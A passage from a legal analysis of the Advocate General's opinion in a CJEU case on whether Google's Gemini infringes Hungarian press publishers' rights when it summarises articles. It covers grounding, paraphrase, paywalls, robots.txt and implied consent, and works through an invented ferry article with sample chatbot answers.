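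According to Digiday, Google is willing to pay for controlled access, for example to archives, to datasets held elsewhere or to work whose owner has opted it out of AI training. For answers that rely on grounding, it wants to distinguish two categories and pay for only one. Google's position is fairly close to the commercial result of Szpunar's approach for factual answers, where a publisher's bargaining power comes from controlling access to the article.

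Google commented mainly on the part of the opinion that favoured it. In the statement that Kitson quotes, a spokesperson welcomed the recognition that EU law permits AI training on publicly available information, a question Szpunar advises the Court not to decide. The spokesperson also said that Gemini "learns linguistic patterns to create original outputs rather than replicating content", and mentioned the controls that let publishers opt out. The statement does not mention circumventing barriers or answers that recognisably retell an article, the two situations in which Szpunar thinks Google could infringe. It describes what a model learns in training, but the remaining dispute is about what Gemini does with an article it has just fetched.

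### The scholars who urge restraint

The European Copyright Society takes no money or instructions from interested parties, and its opinion represents the views of a majority of its members. The society calls Like Company's complaint "plausible" but the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky". It says the court conflates a chatbot, a language model and a search engine, and switches between the press publishers' right and the rights of authors.

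These confusions could affect people outside this dispute, because the reproduction right in Article 2 of Directive 2001/29 belongs to authors, performers, record producers, film producers and broadcasters as well as press publishers. If the judges said that a chatbot "reproduces" whatever it draws on, others would cite that sentence in cases about songs and films, where different conditions apply. If the judges relied on the Hungarian court's description of Gemini, they might also attribute every answer to what the model learned in training, even when the answer came from a page Gemini had just fetched.

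The society advised the Court to consider the first and fourth questions together and to pay close attention to the words "online use". Szpunar did both. João Pedro Quintais, who helped to draft the society's opinion, reviewed the Advocate General's opinion on the Kluwer Copyright Blog the day it appeared. He called it thoughtful and praised its systematic treatment of a badly drafted reference, but noted that the society had not proposed anything like Szpunar's test of systematic recognisability and substitution. The society had urged the Court to stay within the limits of the press publishers' right and not to draw broad conclusions from uncertain facts. Szpunar went further than it recommended by offering a general test for chatbot answers when the only example in the case probably fails it.

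Such restraint would hurt publishers most. If the Court said only that everything depends on the facts, Like Company would return to the Budapest court with little guidance, and the next publisher to sue would be no better off. The advice to separate the technical steps seems sound, and Szpunar shows that a court can follow it and still give useful guidance on answers. The advice to avoid broad conclusions is more debatable, because national courts need some general test even if the first case is a poor one for setting it.

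The society also warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or get a share of the money. Presumably, this is because Google can afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, or to fight them, while a small European developer can't. A broad right might then strengthen Google, the company publishers are complaining about.

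This argument seems more convincing for training than for grounding. Training a model takes an enormous amount of text, and negotiating licences for all of it could be impossible. A chatbot that answers questions about Lake Balaton might manage with licences from a few local publishers. But a new service covering news across the EU would need many licences, and Google would already have the advantage of its search index. The society's warning also doesn't show that a narrow right would be better for creators, who may get nothing if providers need no licence.

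Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, objected to Szpunar's suggestion at the hearing that, to locate the damage, a court might have to look at everything that led to the alleged infringement. According to Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Szpunar had asked Google which country's law should apply. Google replied that Hungarian law could govern an answer shown in Hungary but not training that took place elsewhere. Szpunar then made his suggestion, citing *Acacia*, an earlier case about designs. Google's lawyers objected that copyright consists of separate rights, so copying a book and distributing the copy are different acts. They relied on *Austro-Mechana*, a case on cloud storage. Szpunar answered that the case concerned private copying and didn't support the analogy.

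Guadamuz sided with Google here. In his view, training produces a model that contains no copies as such, so it makes little sense to compare it with printing a book in one country and selling it in another. He compares it instead to someone reading a text in one country and later trying to summarise it in another. The summary is a separate act, whether or not it reproduces the text. He feared that if courts treated training and answering as one act, they would find copying in an answer merely because copying had happened in training, even if the answer contained no protected expression. Copying for training may also be lawful in the country where it happens. When a chatbot uses grounding, its answer may come from a live web page rather than from a training copy of the article.

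His last point is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that models contain no copies. Hacker notes in Verfassungsblog that some scholars reasonably regard a trained model as a copy, because it can reproduce training content exactly when prompted. Guadamuz and his five co-authors accept in the Google-funded paper that models sometimes memorise passages, but they consider this rare for something like a single regional news story. An answer from a freshly retrieved article raises a separate question, whichever side is right about copies in the model.

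He also complained that Szpunar had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably at the hearing. Confusing training with grounding would have been a serious mistake, though many people use "grounding" and "RAG" to mean the same thing. Guadamuz feared that the opinion would merge these acts, but Szpunar gives separate headings to training, the copies made during retrieval and the answer. Keeping them separate partly helps Google, but it also means a publisher can win over an unlawful retrieval even when the answer that follows contains only facts.

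In *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law*, a paper for the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, Jörg Hoffmann (2025) agrees that the Court should engage with the technical details. But he thinks the law, especially the text and data mining exception, has lagged behind the technology since 2019, and that no answer to the Hungarian court's questions could settle everything. He is concerned about protecting human creativity and media plurality, and he thinks competition law will have to address the effects on the press afresh. In the earlier *VG Media* dispute, German publishers tried to make Google pay for showing extracts of their articles in search results.

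On this view, the Court should show restraint because intellectual property law can solve only part of the problem, and competition authorities and legislators should do more. Szpunar similarly writes in his introduction that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's implications. Yet his claim of a fair balance relies on assumptions about bargaining, and Schrepel points out that he cites no competition authority to support them. The European Publishers Council's antitrust complaint fits Hoffmann's approach rather well, even though publishers want much more from copyright law than the scholars who urge restraint.

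### Where they part

A better description of Gemini would narrow the dispute, but four disagreements would remain:

- What counts as an article's form of expression? Like Company would require consent for almost anything after the headline, while Google treats newly composed text as original. The European Copyright Society supplied no test that would fall between them.
- What does a publisher permit by leaving an article open? Google infers permission from the open page. Like Company says it agreed only to display in search engines.
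- Who performs the act when a user asks for a summary? Bonadio and colleagues say the user, and Hacker says the provider. Google's own example is narrower and involves a user who has supplied the article.
- Are the claims about the market true? Publishers say that answers replace visits, and Szpunar thinks that they may complement the press. As summarised by the Court, Like Company's pleadings contain no figure for the visits or income it lost to Gemini.

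## Where free facts end and protected expression begins

Szpunar's test for answers falls between Like Company's rule, which would leave little more than a headline free to use, and Google's view that newly composed text is original. As worded in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the test requires a publisher to show both that its article's form of expression is recognisable in the answer and that the answer reuses so much of it that the user no longer needs the original.

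### Why losing the reader is not enough

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how last night's football match ended, and it replies that the home side won 2–1. The local newspaper sent a reporter who wrote 600 words about the match, which this person will now never read. The answer has replaced the whole article for that reader, but the chatbot was free to give it because it took only the score, which is a fact.

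The words "to such an extent that" link the two conditions. An answer might give every important fact from a long article in plain words but keep one striking phrase of the reporter's. A reader could recognise the article from that phrase and would not need to read it because the answer gave the facts, so a court that checked the conditions separately would find infringement. A publisher could then control facts by attaching a memorable phrase to them. The test makes more sense if it requires that the user can do without the article *because* the answer has taken over its form. Schrepel restates it in much the same way, with a form "recognisable to the point that the reader can dispense with the original".

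On this reading, the test protects some kinds of journalism much better than others. A court would have to ask what readers would have missed if the chatbot had given the same facts in a form unrelated to the article's. Readers of a council meeting report would often miss nothing, since they read it to find out what the council decided, while readers of an interview or a restaurant review may miss most of what they came for. Publishers could fairly object that the EU created the right for the news business, and that this reading does least for ordinary news. But the directive's recital on mere facts supports this reading, and a short news report contains little besides facts.

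It is also unclear whose need counts. The supporter who missed the match still wants the report, while the person who asked for the score doesn't. If courts went by what each user had asked, a narrow question would make almost any answer a substitute for the article. They could instead consider whether the answer would meet the need of someone who would otherwise have read the whole article. The wording of the test fits either approach, but the second seems more workable.

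In cases about databases, EU law has already treated it as harm when a service makes visiting the original site unnecessary. A separate right protects anyone who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. Like the press publishers' right, it does not require originality. In *Innoweb* (2013), the Dutch search engine GasPedaal passed users' queries to a second-hand car site in real time and showed the results on its own pages. The Court found that users no longer needed to visit the original site, and that the service came close to a parasitic competing product. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), a case about a search engine for job advertisements, the Court added that a database owner can object only if the use threatens the owner's chance of recovering the investment.

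GasPedaal worked rather like a grounded chatbot, because it fetched other people's material when a user asked a question and presented it in its own way. But the database right covers the contents themselves, so a service that takes enough facts can infringe it. Article 15 leaves facts free, so substituting for a publication isn't enough to infringe that right. Publishers can't easily rely on the database right instead, because since 2004 the Court has refused to count money spent on creating contents, as opposed to collecting existing ones, and newspapers mostly write their own articles.

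The press release on Szpunar's opinion cites none of these judgments, but he knows the case law well. He was the Advocate General in *CV-Online Latvia*, and in *Pelham* and *Funke Medien*, which are relevant to recognisable form.

### Paraphrase and the meaning of "form"

Since Szpunar doesn't treat paraphrase as a defence in itself, "form" must include something besides wording. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the right protects the form in which a publication presents the facts, and the press release refers to the publication's specific form of expression. Neither lists what that form includes, so anything more detailed is an inference.

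The best support for a broad reading comes from *Infopaq* (2009), in which a Danish media monitoring company searched newspaper articles for its clients' keywords and printed 11-word extracts, each made up of a keyword and the five words on either side. The Court held that the author's own intellectual creation in a newspaper article shows in the form, the manner of presenting the subject and the linguistic expression. Since the Court listed linguistic expression separately, the manner of presentation must be something more than wording. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a Polish technology lawyer, reads Szpunar's opinion along similar lines in Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026). She thinks a chatbot may report events in its own words, but infringes when it copies the style and arrangement of a text closely enough to replace it.

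On that basis, form could plausibly include the reporter's selection of facts, their order, the angle, and the structure of the piece, such as where it starts and which facts it contrasts. But a selection that any competent reporter would make shouldn't count, such as saying where a road accident happened and whether anyone died. Nobody can own an idea, such as that closing a ferry is hard on the sick, so an angle shouldn't count until the reporter has built an article around it.

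In *Mio* and *konektra*, two furniture cases decided in December 2025, the Court held that copyright infringement requires a recognisable reproduction of a work's creative elements and that a similar overall impression isn't enough. If the judges apply that test to Article 15, a publisher will have to show that particular choices in its article, and not just its tone, reappear in the answer.

*Pelham* (2019) is the closest precedent for applying a recognisability test to a right that protects investment. The music producer Moses Pelham had looped about two seconds of a Kraftwerk recording under a rap song. The Court held that a record producer can object to even a very short sample, unless it has been modified so that it is unrecognisable to the ear in the new recording. Szpunar had advised that any sample would infringe, but the Court added the exception for unrecognisable ones.

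But *Pelham* also supports a good argument against the Advocate General. A record producer's right covers the recording, not the song. Another band can imitate the recording note for note without infringing that right, although the composer may have a claim. By analogy, Article 15 would cover the text as the publisher issued it, and a paraphrase would be like a cover version. Close retellings would then be a matter for journalists' copyright, and Like Company doesn't rely on copyright.

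The best reply is that a recording exists separately from the song it contains, while an article has no equivalent to the recording. The directive defines a press publication as a collection made up mainly of literary works, so it's hard to protect the publication without protecting how those works tell their stories. The purpose of the right also supports this reply, because a close retelling can take the value of what a publisher paid for. But the reply depends more on purpose than on the words of Article 15, and a court would have a respectable argument for confining the right to copied text.

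Courts will also need to decide who has to recognise the article. After *Pelham*, the German Federal Court of Justice used the average listener as its standard. Few average readers would recognise an item from balatonkornyeke.hu by its style, so for news, courts presumably have to compare the two texts side by side.

### One article and four answers

An invented article of just under 300 words gives the test something to work on.

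> **Last ferry from Alsórév**
>
> The Alsórév ferry will close on 30 September, after the council voted by seven to four on Monday evening to end its subsidy of 18 million forints a year. János Bereczki, who has run the ferry for 31 years, heard the news from a passenger on Tuesday, because nobody from the council had told him by the time he cast off. He took three passengers, two bicycles and a goat across the river that morning. He has never charged for an animal, and he didn't charge for the goat, which would not get off. The mayor, Éva Somlai, says the council had no choice. The ferry carried 41,000 people in 2010 and 6,200 last year. A road bridge opened nine kilometres downstream in 2014, and most people drive. Two of Tuesday's passengers, who don't drive, were going to the doctor in Felsőrév because Alsórév has none. The crossing takes six minutes, while the bus takes an hour and ten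 minutes by way of the bridge. The last bus back leaves at 2.15, fifteen minutes after the surgery opens. Somlai says she has asked the bus company for a later service, but a spokesman for the company said on Wednesday that it had received no such request. The same council budget includes 22 million forints for a viewing platform overlooking the landing stage on the Alsórév bank, due to open in spring. Bereczki turns 64 in October. The council has offered him a job in the parks department, and he says he will think about it.

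Assume that the chatbot reached the article lawfully, so that only the answer matters.

A user asks when the ferry closes, and the chatbot answers, "The ferry will close on 30 September." This copies the article's sentence word for word, but there are few other ways to give the date. The sentence is free to use because it states a fact, and almost certainly also because it is a very short extract.

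**The facts in new words and a new order.** A user asks what is happening to the ferry.

> Alsórév council has voted 7–4 to end the annual subsidy of 18 million forints for the village's river ferry, which will close on 30 September. Passenger numbers fell from 41,000 in 2010 to 6,200 last year, and there has been a road bridge nearby since 2014. Residents without cars will need a 70-minute bus ride to reach the doctor in Felsőrév. The council has budgeted 22 million forints for a viewing platform on the same stretch of river.

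Most people who read the answer won't open the article. But the answer starts with the decision, as a news agency would, and leaves out the ferryman and his goat, so it is fairly clearly free under the test. The only doubt is about the viewing platform, which the reporter found in the budget and contrasted with the cut. If that selection alone were protected form, hardly any useful summary would be safe.

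**A condensed retelling.** A user names the article and asks for a summary.

> János Bereczki ferried three people, two bikes and a goat to Felsőrév on Tuesday. The goat travelled free, as usual. A passenger told him that the council had voted the night before to close the ferry service he has run for 31 years. The mayor blames falling demand since the bridge opened. But two of the passengers were going to the doctor, a trip that takes six minutes by boat and 70 by bus, and the last bus home leaves 15 minutes after the surgery opens. Meanwhile, the council is paying for a platform overlooking the landing stage. Bereczki has been offered work in the parks, but first he had to coax the goat off the boat.

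The answer copies no sentence from the article and is less than half as long. However, like the article, it opens with the crossing, has the ferryman learn the news from a passenger, contrasts the bus with the surgery hours and ends with the goat. It probably infringes, but this isn't clear, because the result depends on order and structure counting as form, which is the inference drawn from *Infopaq*. Google could correctly say that every item is a fact, but the chatbot took their arrangement. Google could also say that the reader still needs the article for the size of the vote and the subsidy. That argument seems weaker, because anybody who wanted those figures would have been better served by the second answer.

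In **a near copy**, the chatbot swaps some words for synonyms, leaves out the paragraph about the bus company and repeats the rest of the text. This meets both conditions, so the result is clear if the copying is attributable to Google. The example is plausible because, according to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Hungarian court stated that Gemini can display an article's content on request.

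Providers may complain that the test is too vague to follow, because the second and third answers contain many of the same facts and a provider has to know in advance which kind its system will generate. But courts have always had to separate facts from expression case by case, and unlike most defendants, a chatbot provider has both texts before the user sees anything, so its system can compare them. A check for matching words would catch the near copy but miss the condensed retelling. To reduce such retellings, a provider could instruct the model to start with the main facts and not to follow the order of a single source, which would turn most answers of the third kind into answers of the second.

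### Several articles, and one exclusive fact

Suppose that five newspapers have covered the ferry and the chatbot combines their articles. The reader no longer needs to read any of them, but no single article's way of telling the story is recognisable in the answer. The test refers to the form of the publication that the chatbot retrieved, so a court would presumably compare the answer with each article separately and find no infringement. Publishers may resent that a chatbot is less likely to infringe when it uses more of their articles, but journalists and historians also combine reports from several sources to produce their own accounts.

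Some variants are harder. If the answer retells one newspaper's article and adds a sentence from each of the others, the additions shouldn't take it outside that newspaper's right. If all five articles come from the same newspaper, the publisher might argue that the court should compare the answer with its publication as a whole, since the directive defines a press publication as a collection. If five sites have printed the same news agency report, the form is easy to recognise but doesn't show which publisher the text came from. Article 15 prevents a site with a non-exclusive licence for the text from using its right against other licensees. A chatbot provider without a licence doesn't have that protection, and could perhaps face five claims over the same paragraphs.

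An exclusive is a different kind of hard case because the result is clear but seems unfair. A newspaper might spend six months establishing that a minister secretly owns part of a company that won a state contract, then publish a 4,000-word article whose main finding a chatbot conveys in 15 words. If access was lawful, the newspaper has no claim under the test, even though the chatbot has reported the part of the article that cost the most to produce.

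A right in the fact itself would be worse, because the newspaper could then decide which online services may tell people about the minister. The public interest in spreading such a story is very strong, and other news sites will repeat it within the hour anyway. The newspaper has a better argument if the user then asks how the reporters know. Each document and witness is a fact, but an answer that reveals them in the order the reporters chose, with the same turns in the story, starts to resemble the condensed retelling of the ferry story.

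### The dolphin answer

Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the dolphin answer does not appear to meet the test. Rzeczpospolita notes that Szpunar leaves the final assessment to the Hungarian court. According to the same newspaper, Like Company says instead that Gemini gave an extensive summary, with fragments of the article, that was exhaustive enough to replace it.

According to the opinion, Gemini's answer contains "a series of statements finding no basis in that publication". If a court sets those statements aside, only the bare fact of the singer's plan remains, so the answer seems to fail the first condition.

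The second condition is harder to apply because "need" can mean two things. The user asked for a summary and received a plausible one, so they may well have left satisfied. But they still needed the article to correct their belief in a pool that it never mentioned. An invented answer can replace an article if "need" means what the user feels, but not if it means what the user would need in order to know what the article reports. The dolphin answer fails the first condition whichever meaning applies, but another case might depend on the distinction.

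An unattractive consequence of the objective reading is that a provider becomes safer as its chatbot's summaries get worse. The publisher still loses the visit, and its readers are misinformed as well. The best answer is that Article 15 was meant to protect publications against copying, not to guarantee accuracy. People harmed by a false answer may have other claims, for example in defamation, and a provider whose chatbot invents the news will lose users. Hallucination also protects the provider less than it might seem, because the condensed retelling about the ferry would still have followed the article from the first crossing to the goat if it had included a made-up quotation from the mayor.

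### More protection than copyright, or less?

Article 15 covers plain news items that copyright may not, but under Szpunar's test it is harder to infringe than copyright. A publisher suing over a chatbot's answer under Article 15 has to show that the answer removes any need to read the newspaper. The Court did not require this for copyright in *Infopaq*. It accepted that even an 11-word extract could infringe if it contained the author's own intellectual creation, and left that assessment to the Danish courts. For a well-written feature, a publisher that holds the journalist's rights would therefore usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

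The two rights needn't match, but it's odd if a right that EU legislators added to strengthen publishers' position gives them less protection than their journalists already had.

The lack of an originality requirement causes a more practical problem with the plainest texts. In *Funke Medien* (2019), the German government sued a newspaper group for copyright infringement after it published leaked military reports on Afghanistan. The Court held that if such reports are purely informative, the information and its expression become inseparable, and copyright doesn't protect them. Much the same is true of a news item such as "A lorry overturned near Siófok at 6 a.m. Nobody was hurt. Police have closed one lane."

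Copyright can leave a short news item unprotected if it only states three facts in the obvious order, because such an item isn't original. Article 15 doesn't require originality, so it protects the item while leaving its facts free. But a chatbot that gives those facts in the same order will produce nearly the same text. If that infringes, the publisher controls the facts, and if it doesn't, the right does little to protect the short reports it was supposed to cover.

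One option is to protect the plainest news items only against word-for-word copying and to allow any real rewording. An aggregator that republished hundreds of them verbatim would infringe, which fits the legislators' purpose. A chatbot could easily avoid infringement by changing the words, so paraphrase would be a defence in practice for these items, even though it isn't one in principle. This seems a sensible result, but it would disappoint a publisher such as Like Company if most of its articles are short and factual.

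### The exclusion for very short extracts

The directive's exclusion for individual words and very short extracts depends on length, while Szpunar's test depends on what the answer does for the reader. The condensed retelling of the ferry story may therefore infringe even though it contains no significant extract.

This difference causes a serious problem with answers that quote. Suppose a chatbot repeats the first two paragraphs about the ferryman word for word, then links to the article. The quotation is nearly 90 words, a third of the text. The article's form is obviously recognisable, but the reader will probably still want to know about the bridge, the doctor and the goat, so under a literal reading of the test there is no infringement. However, the directive gives publishers a right against reproduction "in whole or in part" and exempts only very short extracts, and a third of an article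 is hard to describe as very short.

This is a strong objection, because Szpunar's second condition would then allow more copying than the legislators did. In *Pelham* and *Funke Medien*, the Court refused to let national courts add exceptions to those in the 2001 copyright directive. A requirement of substitution could look like a new exception that the judges had written into the definition of the right.

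The best way to defend the test is to limit it to answers that rework an article, where a court needs some way to tell a retelling from a report of the facts. The exclusion and the quotation exception would then govern verbatim passages. That reading would fit the directive well. It fits the press release less well, because its formula covers chatbot answers whether or not they quote.

Another possibility is to interpret "very short" by substitution, in keeping with recital 58's concern that the right stay effective. On this view, an extract stops being very short when it satisfies readers who would otherwise have opened the article. This gives the exclusion some content without setting a word count. But it can't bring the 90-word quotation within the exclusion, because an extract doesn't become very short just by leaving the reader curious.

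Somebody who asks follow-up questions about the vote, then the cost, then the doctor may receive several extracts that are each short enough to be used freely. In *Infopaq* the Court considered that a monitoring service could print many extracts from one article, and that together they might reproduce original parts of it. The same reasoning would let a court add up the answers in a conversation. A court could do this more easily if the chatbot systematically repeated the same form in its answers to other users, and such repetition also matters for the making-available right.

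### The New York ruling on substitutive summaries

American publishers have made a similar complaint under ordinary copyright law. In *Advance Local Media v Cohere*, a group that includes Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian is suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose chatbot also retrieves articles to answer questions. The publishers object to verbatim copies and to what they call "substitutive summaries", which follow an article closely enough to take its place.

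Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they conveyed only facts and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025. She accepted that copyright doesn't protect facts, but the publishers' example summaries mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase, and she could not rule out that a reasonable jury would find them substantially similar to the articles' protected expression. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, so it supports publishers much less than a finding of infringement would.

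The ruling fits Szpunar's view that a provider can't rely on paraphrase alone. Under either approach, the condensed retelling about the ferry would be more likely to infringe than the reordered facts. The approaches differ in how they treat the loss of readers. In an American court, infringement depends on the expression the defendant took, and harm to the market is considered later, if the defendant argues fair use. Szpunar makes that harm part of infringement itself, so a publisher could lose in Europe over a close paraphrase if readers would still want to read the article, yet have a case in New York if the article was original enough for copyright.

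## Copies made during retrieval: paywalls, blocked bots and consent

In the four ferry examples, the chatbot had reached the article lawfully. Suppose instead that it had bypassed a paywall. Anyone may still repeat the fact that the ferry will close on 30 September, but on Szpunar's approach there would already be an infringing copy, normally of the whole article, before the model generated a word.

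### Where grounding makes copies

The reproduction right covers temporary and indirect copies, so it doesn't matter that no user ever sees them. A grounded chatbot may hold an article in up to three places:

- **The search index.** The search engine's bot collected the page earlier, perhaps weeks before anyone asked about it, and the copy may last for as long as the page stays in the index.
- **A cache or working copy.** When the question comes in, the system fetches the page or takes a recently stored version.
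- **The model's context.** Software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model. The system may keep them for follow-up questions.

Converting text into tokens makes little legal difference, because software can turn the tokens back into exactly the same text. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google denies that Gemini stores or retrieves copies of articles. Szpunar writes in a heading of his opinion that grounding "may involve the making of technical reproductions", so the Hungarian court would still have to find out which copies Gemini made.

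The next heading describes these copies as "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. A rule at either extreme would be hard to defend. If every technical copy needed permission, publishers could stop chatbots from reporting facts by objecting to the copies needed to read the articles. If no technical copy needed permission, a provider could copy an entire paywalled archive, as long as its chatbot reported only the facts.

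### Two exceptions that could free these copies

The copyright exception for some temporary copies, in Article 5(1) of the 2001 directive, also limits the press publishers' right. To qualify, a copy must be transient or incidental, and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable a lawful use, or a transmission between third parties by an intermediary, and it must have no independent economic significance.

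Google can find support for relying on this exception in the later history of *Infopaq*. In 2009 the Court held that a copy is transient only if the process deletes it automatically once it is no longer needed, which ruled out Infopaq's printouts. When the dispute returned in 2012, the Court accepted that scanning newspaper articles to help staff write summaries could serve a lawful use, since neither EU nor Danish law restricted writing summaries. A chatbot's account of the facts looks like a lawful use in the same sense. In a 2014 case about the media monitoring service Meltwater, the Court also exempted the copies a browser makes on a reader's screen and in its cache, although cached copies can remain after the reader leaves the page.

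The exception fits the text in the model's context fairly well, provided the system deletes that text afterwards. It fits the search index badly, because an index copy is made before anyone asks a question and is kept to help answer later ones. That makes it hard to call the copy transient, or incidental to a particular answer.

Lawful access matters here too. In *Filmspeler* (2017), a case about media players sold with ready-made links to pirated films, the Court refused to exempt the temporary copies made during streaming. It stressed that buyers deliberately chose unauthorised sources. A provider that knowingly bypassed a paywall would have a similar problem, even if its system deleted the article a second later.

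The text and data mining exception is the other exception that might apply. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", which is broad enough to cover grounding. Grounding fits the usual idea of mining less well, because a miner typically looks for patterns across many texts, whereas someone who asks for a summary wants to know what one article says. The exception allows copies to be kept longer, for as long as mining requires. Its condition of lawful access is easy to meet on an open site, because the recitals count material freely available online as lawfully accessible.

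Neither the press release nor the opinion's headings identify the exception that Szpunar applies to grounding. His summary of the legislation suggests the mining exception, because it quotes that one and omits the exception for temporary copies, but he needed the mining exception anyway for the questions about training. The test in the press release looks more like the exception for temporary copies, because it depends on whether access was lawful and whether the answer stays within what the law leaves free, with no separate step for a publisher's reservation.

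The choice of exception matters in practice because a publisher can exclude its works from the mining exception by reserving its rights, but not from the Article 5(1) exception for temporary copies. Under Recital 9 of the 2019 directive, the temporary-copies exception continues to apply to mining that stays within its limits. A provider whose copies met all the conditions of Article 5(1) could therefore disregard a reservation, at least under copyright law.

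### What counts as an effective barrier

The Court of Justice of the European Union says access is unlawful "in particular" if the chatbot circumvents effective technical measures. The natural source for the meaning of that phrase is the definition in the 2001 directive, which also applies to the press publishers' right. Under that definition, a measure is effective if the rightholder controls use of the material through an access control or a protection process that achieves its protective purpose.

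A barrier can be "effective" even if some people can get round it, since a law against circumvention would otherwise be unnecessary. The same question arises with geo-blocking, which restricts access to a website by country. In *Anne Frank Fonds*, the Dutch Supreme Court asked whether such a block is enough when some visitors can evade it. Digital Policy Alert's *Advocate General issued opinion on effective geo-blocking and communication to public* records the Advocate General's opinion of 15 January 2026 in that case.

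Like a paywall, a login requirement should count, even if registration is free, because it controls who gets the text. Server-side blocking that recognises bots and refuses to send them the page should also count, because it achieves its purpose of preventing scraping.

Robots.txt is harder to classify because a bot that ignores it still receives the page. In the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, a federal judge in New York refused to treat robots.txt as a measure that effectively controls access, and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign. The American and EU definitions of such measures are similar enough for the ruling to be worrying for publishers, although American law isn't a guide to the EU directive.

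The opinion gives some support for treating robots.txt as an effective barrier. At point 227, which Schrepel quotes, Szpunar mentions robots.txt together with "other measures designed to block those bots", which suggests that the file itself is a way of blocking them. But he is discussing consent there, not the meaning of "effective". It seems more likely that robots.txt alone fails the test for an effective barrier, and that its legal value lies in reserving rights.

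Szpunar clearly accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out of AI training. KIberblick reports that he also names Google-Extended, a label that a publisher can use in robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses without shutting out Google's search bot. He considers uniform standards ideal and thinks they are on the way. But not every such signal necessarily works for grounding. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have said they will respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, but KIberblick points out that it covers only training. A publisher that used only this signal would not have opted out of a chatbot fetching its current news.

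A robots.txt file that blocks only named bots may also fail to reserve a publisher's rights against companies whose bots it doesn't name. In a 2024 dispute between Dutch news publishers and the monitoring service HowardsHome, the Amsterdam District Court found that the publishers hadn't effectively reserved their rights against the service, because their robots.txt files excluded only particular AI bots.

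Written terms of use are an even weaker barrier. If the mining exception governs grounding, terms that crawlers can interpret might reserve rights for grounding as they can for training. But a sentence in the terms doesn't technically restrict access, so it is unlikely to make access unlawful under the formula in the press release, though the words "in particular" leave some room for argument. A publisher might also have a claim in contract, since the Court accepted in *Ryanair* (2015) that a website owner can restrict the use of an unprotected database by contract. That claim requires an agreement, however, and there may be none if a bot fetches a page without accepting anything.

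### Whether an open page implies consent

Google argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open has implicitly consented to their use in a chatbot's answers. It can point to several rulings on links. In *Svensson* (2014), the Court held that a website does not need permission to link to newspaper articles that are freely available elsewhere online. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), it said that the journalists in *Svensson* could be regarded as having authorised communication to all internet users, because they had agreed to unrestricted publication.

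*VG Bild-Kunst* (2021) is more helpful to Google. The case concerned framing, where one site displays another's material inside its own page. The Court held that a rightholder who wants to limit consent to framing must use effective technical measures, because others would otherwise struggle to find out what the rightholder had permitted. A chatbot provider could argue that it faces the same uncertainty on millions of sites. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already gone further in 2010, finding that an artist who put pictures on her website without blocking search engines had consented to thumbnails in Google's image search.

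But a link differs from a copy because it stops working if the publisher deletes the article, and until then it sends readers to the publisher's own page. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil downloaded a photograph from a travel website for a presentation, which the school then posted on its site. The Court held that the school needed the photographer's permission to post it, even though anyone could view the photograph on the travel site without restriction. Otherwise, a photographer who agreed to one publication would lose control over all the others.

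*Soulier and Doke* is also much less favourable to Google than its remark about *Svensson* suggests. French legislation let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The Court accepted that consent can be implicit, but only in strictly defined circumstances. Authors must actually be informed of the future use and how to forbid it, so silence from someone unaware of the use isn't enough. On that standard, Like Company could hardly have consented to a use that Google hadn't told it about.

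Szpunar rejects Google's argument for a more practical reason. At point 227, he writes that the bots that collect pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search, and that in Google's case the same bots do both. Blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore leave its site open because it wants readers from Google Search, so a court can't tell from its failure to block the bot whether it agreed to the chatbot. Schrepel also cites point 159, where Szpunar says the web rested on a bargain in which sites accepted crawling in return for traffic. Permission given on those terms doesn't obviously extend to a service that may not send readers to the site.

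Google-Extended complicates this reasoning. According to Google's documentation for website owners, the label covers grounding in the Gemini app as well as training, and doesn't affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Google Search. If that is right, a publisher can refuse Gemini without the penalty that point 227 describes, and Google could argue that a publisher who doesn't use the label has made a choice. But that argument can't apply to the months before September 2023, when Google introduced the label. By then the dolphin article had been out for two months, and more than three months of the period covered by Like Company's claim had passed.

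Even for later articles, the argument should fail under *Soulier and Doke*. A setting in Google's documentation doesn't show that a small Hungarian publisher knew what Gemini would do with its articles. An exclusive right would also be worth little if every company could create its own opt-out and treat anyone who hadn't used it as having agreed. Szpunar's conclusion therefore seems right, although it would be more secure if it rested on the Court's strict conditions for implicit consent instead of how Google organises its bots.

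Access to an open page can be lawful even without the publisher's implied consent. In the Meltwater case, an exception allowed readers to make browser copies without the publishers' permission. An exception may likewise cover a chatbot provider's copy when the publisher hasn't agreed to the copying but hasn't restricted access either.

### Three websites and one factual answer

Suppose the ferry article appears on three websites with different access arrangements, and each time the chatbot gives only the facts, in new words and a new order.

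Balatonkornyeke.hu is an open site. The chatbot's access to it is lawful and its answer takes no protected expression, so on Szpunar's approach there is no infringement, even though the publisher never consented. The main doubt concerns storage. If Google keeps the text for later, unrelated answers, it may have to justify a lasting copy that Article 5(1) does not cover. The Hungarian court would then need to consider the text and data mining exception and whether Like Company had reserved its rights at the time.

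In the least certain of the three cases, a site's robots.txt reservation clearly excludes use by AI chatbots, no technical block enforces it, and the system copies the page anyway.

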